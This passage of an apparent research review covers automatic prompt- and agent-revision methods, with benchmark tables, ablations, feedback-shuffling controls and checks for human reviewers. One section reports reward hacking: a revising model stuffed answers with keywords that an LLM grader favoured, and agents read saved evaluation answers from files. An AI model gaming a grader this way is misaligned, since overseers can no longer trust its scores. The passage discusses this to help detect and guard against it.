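| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The two MATH-500 searches had the same validation gain, but only GEPA's carried over to the test set. SkillOpt had tested 20 candidates on 50 problems, while GEPA had fully tested three on 100, so one of SkillOpt's candidates was much more likely to score well by chance.

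This check can't catch every bad revision. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's score on the selection set rose from 62.0% to 77.6%, but its test score fell by 3.2 points. The starting score on the selection set was about 20 points below Qwen's baseline on the test. That gap is too large for sampling error, so something else probably differed between the two measurements. An earlier full run of SkillOpt produced a different document that lowered Qwen's test score by only 0.3 points, so the harm also varies between runs.

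### Output rules or lessons about failures

Giummarra and colleagues inspected every MATH-500 problem where DeepSeek's result changed to find out what GEPA had improved. The new prompt turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

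In 12 of the 18 improvements, the model originally used up its 4,096 output tokens without giving an answer. In the other six, its original answer was mathematically correct but in the wrong format, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematical reasoning.

GEPA's prompt tells the model to output only the final answer, to keep exact values such as 12π, and to write multiple-choice answers in the form "(C)". It also contains a few mathematical reminders, but the inspection found no sign that they helped. GEPA learned the output rules from real failures, such as unfinished answers, which a user would want fixed. But noticing that an answer is missing is much easier than finding the early step that made a long episode fail, so the gain is weak evidence that the loop can diagnose an agent's mistakes.

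Qwen's gain may have a different cause. Only one call timed out under each prompt, and 15 of the 19 problems it gained overall were in intermediate algebra. Its new prompt warned against exhaustive searches and loops, which is closer to advice about method. No one inspected its answers in a similar way, so either better reasoning or more completed answers could explain the gain.

The SkillOpt documents show how specific lessons can fail. The MATH-500 document included facts about a regular octahedron and an 8-15-17 triangle, apparently taken from particular training problems. The HotpotQA document favoured complete phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". That matched the answer key on a few selection questions but lengthened many test answers. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt had a similar rule and did much less harm, so the rule can't explain the whole loss.

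### Which parts of an evolved agent help

Giummarra and colleagues tested single answers, not agents. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agents revised by four methods, including GEPA and the method from Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). The agents all ran on GPT-5.4, and the tests covered two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex, and two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank. Each agent attempted every task eight times.

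The average pass rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents. All 16 solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, and all failed every attempt at some tasks that the original had solved. One agent's average rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten such tasks. Some of this turnover is luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight attempts only 57% of the time, so even an unchanged agent would appear to gain and lose tasks.

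Wang and colleagues then split eight of the revised agents into two parts and added each part separately to the original agent. The table shows average pass rates. HyperAgents, one of the methods in the table, can also revise its own revision procedure.

| Agent | Original | With one part | With the other part | Complete revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4% | 28.2% (display of tool outputs) | 32.1% (instructions) | 32.9% |
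| Banking, MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4% | 34.4% (direct access to tools) | 32.0% (instructions) | 32.6% |
| Banking, Codex, AHE | 30.3% | 29.6% (guidance added by code) | 34.8% (prompt and skills) | 36.2% |
| Banking, Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3% | 37.2% (guidance added by code) | 36.5% (skills) | 36.9% |
| Terminal, MiniSWE, AHE | 65.9% | 67.7% (instructions) | 69.1% (checks before submission) | 70.2% |
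| Terminal, MiniSWE, GEPA | 65.9% | 67.3% (task guidance) | 64.0% (choice of shell) | 68.5% |
| Terminal, Codex, AHE | 69.9% | 70.2% (prompt and skills) | 69.9% (context handling) | 72.1% |
| Terminal, Codex, HyperAgents | 69.9% | 69.1% (instructions) | 68.0% (software set-up) | 72.6% |

On the banking tasks, written instructions accounted for much of the gain. In the coding test by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, the revised system prompt made results worse when used on its own. On the terminal tasks, the individual parts made little difference. Gaps of a point or two could be noise.

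For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the original agents a short generic reminder, such as one to inspect the available tools and verify the result. Fifteen of the 16 parts beat the matching reminder, which the researchers take as evidence that specific changes work better than general advice. But the reminder lowered Codex's scores on both benchmarks, so in those cases it was easier to beat than the original agent. Eleven of the 16 parts beat the original agent.

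### Edits that arrive together

Several edits in one revision can hide each other's effects. In the second row of the table, direct access to tools alone added 7.0 points and the instructions alone added 4.6. If these effects added up, the complete agent would have scored 39.0%, but it scored 32.6%, a shortfall of 6.4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 11.7). Both parts may have fixed the same failures, or the instructions may have interfered with the tools. A loop that tested only the complete revision would have kept both parts and missed the higher-scoring agent with only the tools.

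Testing each edit separately can also mislead. In the last row, both parts scored below the original agent, yet the complete revision scored above it. The parts may work only in combination. The terminal revisions also included changes that neither part contained, and one of those may have helped. To separate the effects of two edits, a designer needs four versions of the agent: one with neither edit, one with each edit alone, and one with both.

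Wang and colleagues also improved an existing method by changing how it selects agents, analyses traces, writes revisions and accepts them. The new method raised average pass rates by 3.5 to 7.9 points over the original agents, but because they made all four changes together, the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

A stricter filter isn't always better. Wang and colleagues applied a rule that accepted a revision only if its average score rose and its losses on individual tasks averaged no more than five points. This rule kept the best agent in only six of 16 small pools. The methods' own rules, most of which accept any revision that completes its evaluation, kept it in 15.

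The strict rule relied on two attempts at each of about 20 tasks, which is too few for a limit of five points. On a task that an agent passes half the time, comparing two attempts with two more by the same agent gives an average apparent loss of 19 points. The rule must therefore have rejected some revisions because of bad luck.

### Replacing the feedback text

If feedback improves prompts because it contains correct diagnoses, replacing it with wrong, shuffled or empty text should remove the improvement. Melcer and colleagues' test with wrong answers was one such control, and it caused no significant loss. They also had a model improve the prompt without seeing any examples. This raised accuracy on the science questions and arithmetic problems, but feedback from examples did better on the arithmetic problems and logic puzzles.

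Zhou and Cheng ran a similar control with a search based on GEPA. In some versions, the revising model saw only the task description and the current prompt. The last column leaves out LiveBench-Math, which had by far the largest gains.

| What the revising model read | Minibatch test | Average gain on five benchmarks | Average gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | No | 1.4 | 0.0 |
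| No examples | Yes | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A random mix of successes and failures | Yes | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| A balanced mix | Yes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Failures only | Yes | 8.0 | 1.5 |

On four of the five benchmarks combined, revisions written without examples did at least as well as those based on examples, as long as the system tested them. Feedback mattered much more on LiveBench-Math, where showing the model examples of failures raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%, while tested revisions written without examples reached only 46.3%. Each version had only one search per benchmark, so differences of a point or two mean little.

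*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared a language model's edits with random edits in a system that ranks candidates from laboratory measurements, and found no detectable difference in ranking quality. Replacing the diagnostic report with a bare score also made almost no difference.

Shuffled feedback is a better control than no feedback because it preserves the amount and style of the text. *MetaShare* (2026) describes such a test for agents that revise themselves. The test keeps every description of a past modification but attaches each one to the wrong record, so the descriptions no longer match the outcomes. If the agents then improve less, the model must have been using the match between description and outcome, not just the extra text.

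*SRPO* (2026) ran this kind of test while training a model's weights. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored about 73% with reflections on the right problems, 66.5% with reflections on unrelated problems, and 65.8% with none. The content of the reflections mattered, but training weights is a different process from revising a prompt. The prompt experiments with measured results used short questions, so they don't show whether correct diagnoses matter more when an agent's episodes last hundreds of steps.

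### Revisions that exploit the scorer

A revision can also raise the score by exploiting a weakness in the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model graded an agent's written reasons. The revising model detected that certain keywords raised the grade and instructed the agent to begin every answer with a standard passage full of them. The score rose, but the passage added nothing. In early runs of the same project, agents with access to files found saved results from previous evaluations and read the answers.

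Tuning the grader on a few examples may not prevent this. That project adjusted its grader until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but the same grader agreed only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

More validation tasks don't help if the same flawed grader scores them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues for keeping evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. For the refund agent, a person could check a sample of reports against the shop's accounts.

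An advantage of revising prompts instead of weights is that an instruction to exploit the grader may be visible in the text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. It measures how often the exploit is explicit in the prompt or the model's written reasoning. A reviewer can look for instructions that raise the grader's score without helping the user, though one such as "give complete phrases" may look harmless.

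### What a human reviewer can check

Suppose the revising model proposes the rule "request further pages until there are none left" and cites the line `next_page: 2` in a failed episode. A reviewer can check several things without running the agent:

- The line appears in the trace, and the agent never requested page 2.
- The prompt doesn't already contain the rule. If it does, the agent ignored it, and repeating it may not help.
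- The rule applies to other tasks and doesn't contain an answer or detail from this one.
- The revision contains no unrelated edits.

The reviewer can't tell from the citation whether page 2 would have corrected the total. A prediction adds another check. In AHE, the revising model records which tasks the change should fix and which it might harm. If the diagnosis is right, the refund agent should improve on lists with several pages and stay about the same on single-page lists. An improvement mainly on single-page lists would suggest that the edit helped for another reason, or that the score rose by chance.

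Reviewers should also form their own view before they read the model's explanation. When eight experts reviewed the four changes to Wang and colleagues' revision method, each chose a direction from the evidence before seeing the proposal. On average, six of the eight chose the same direction as the proposal, and between six and seven then judged it reasonable enough to test.
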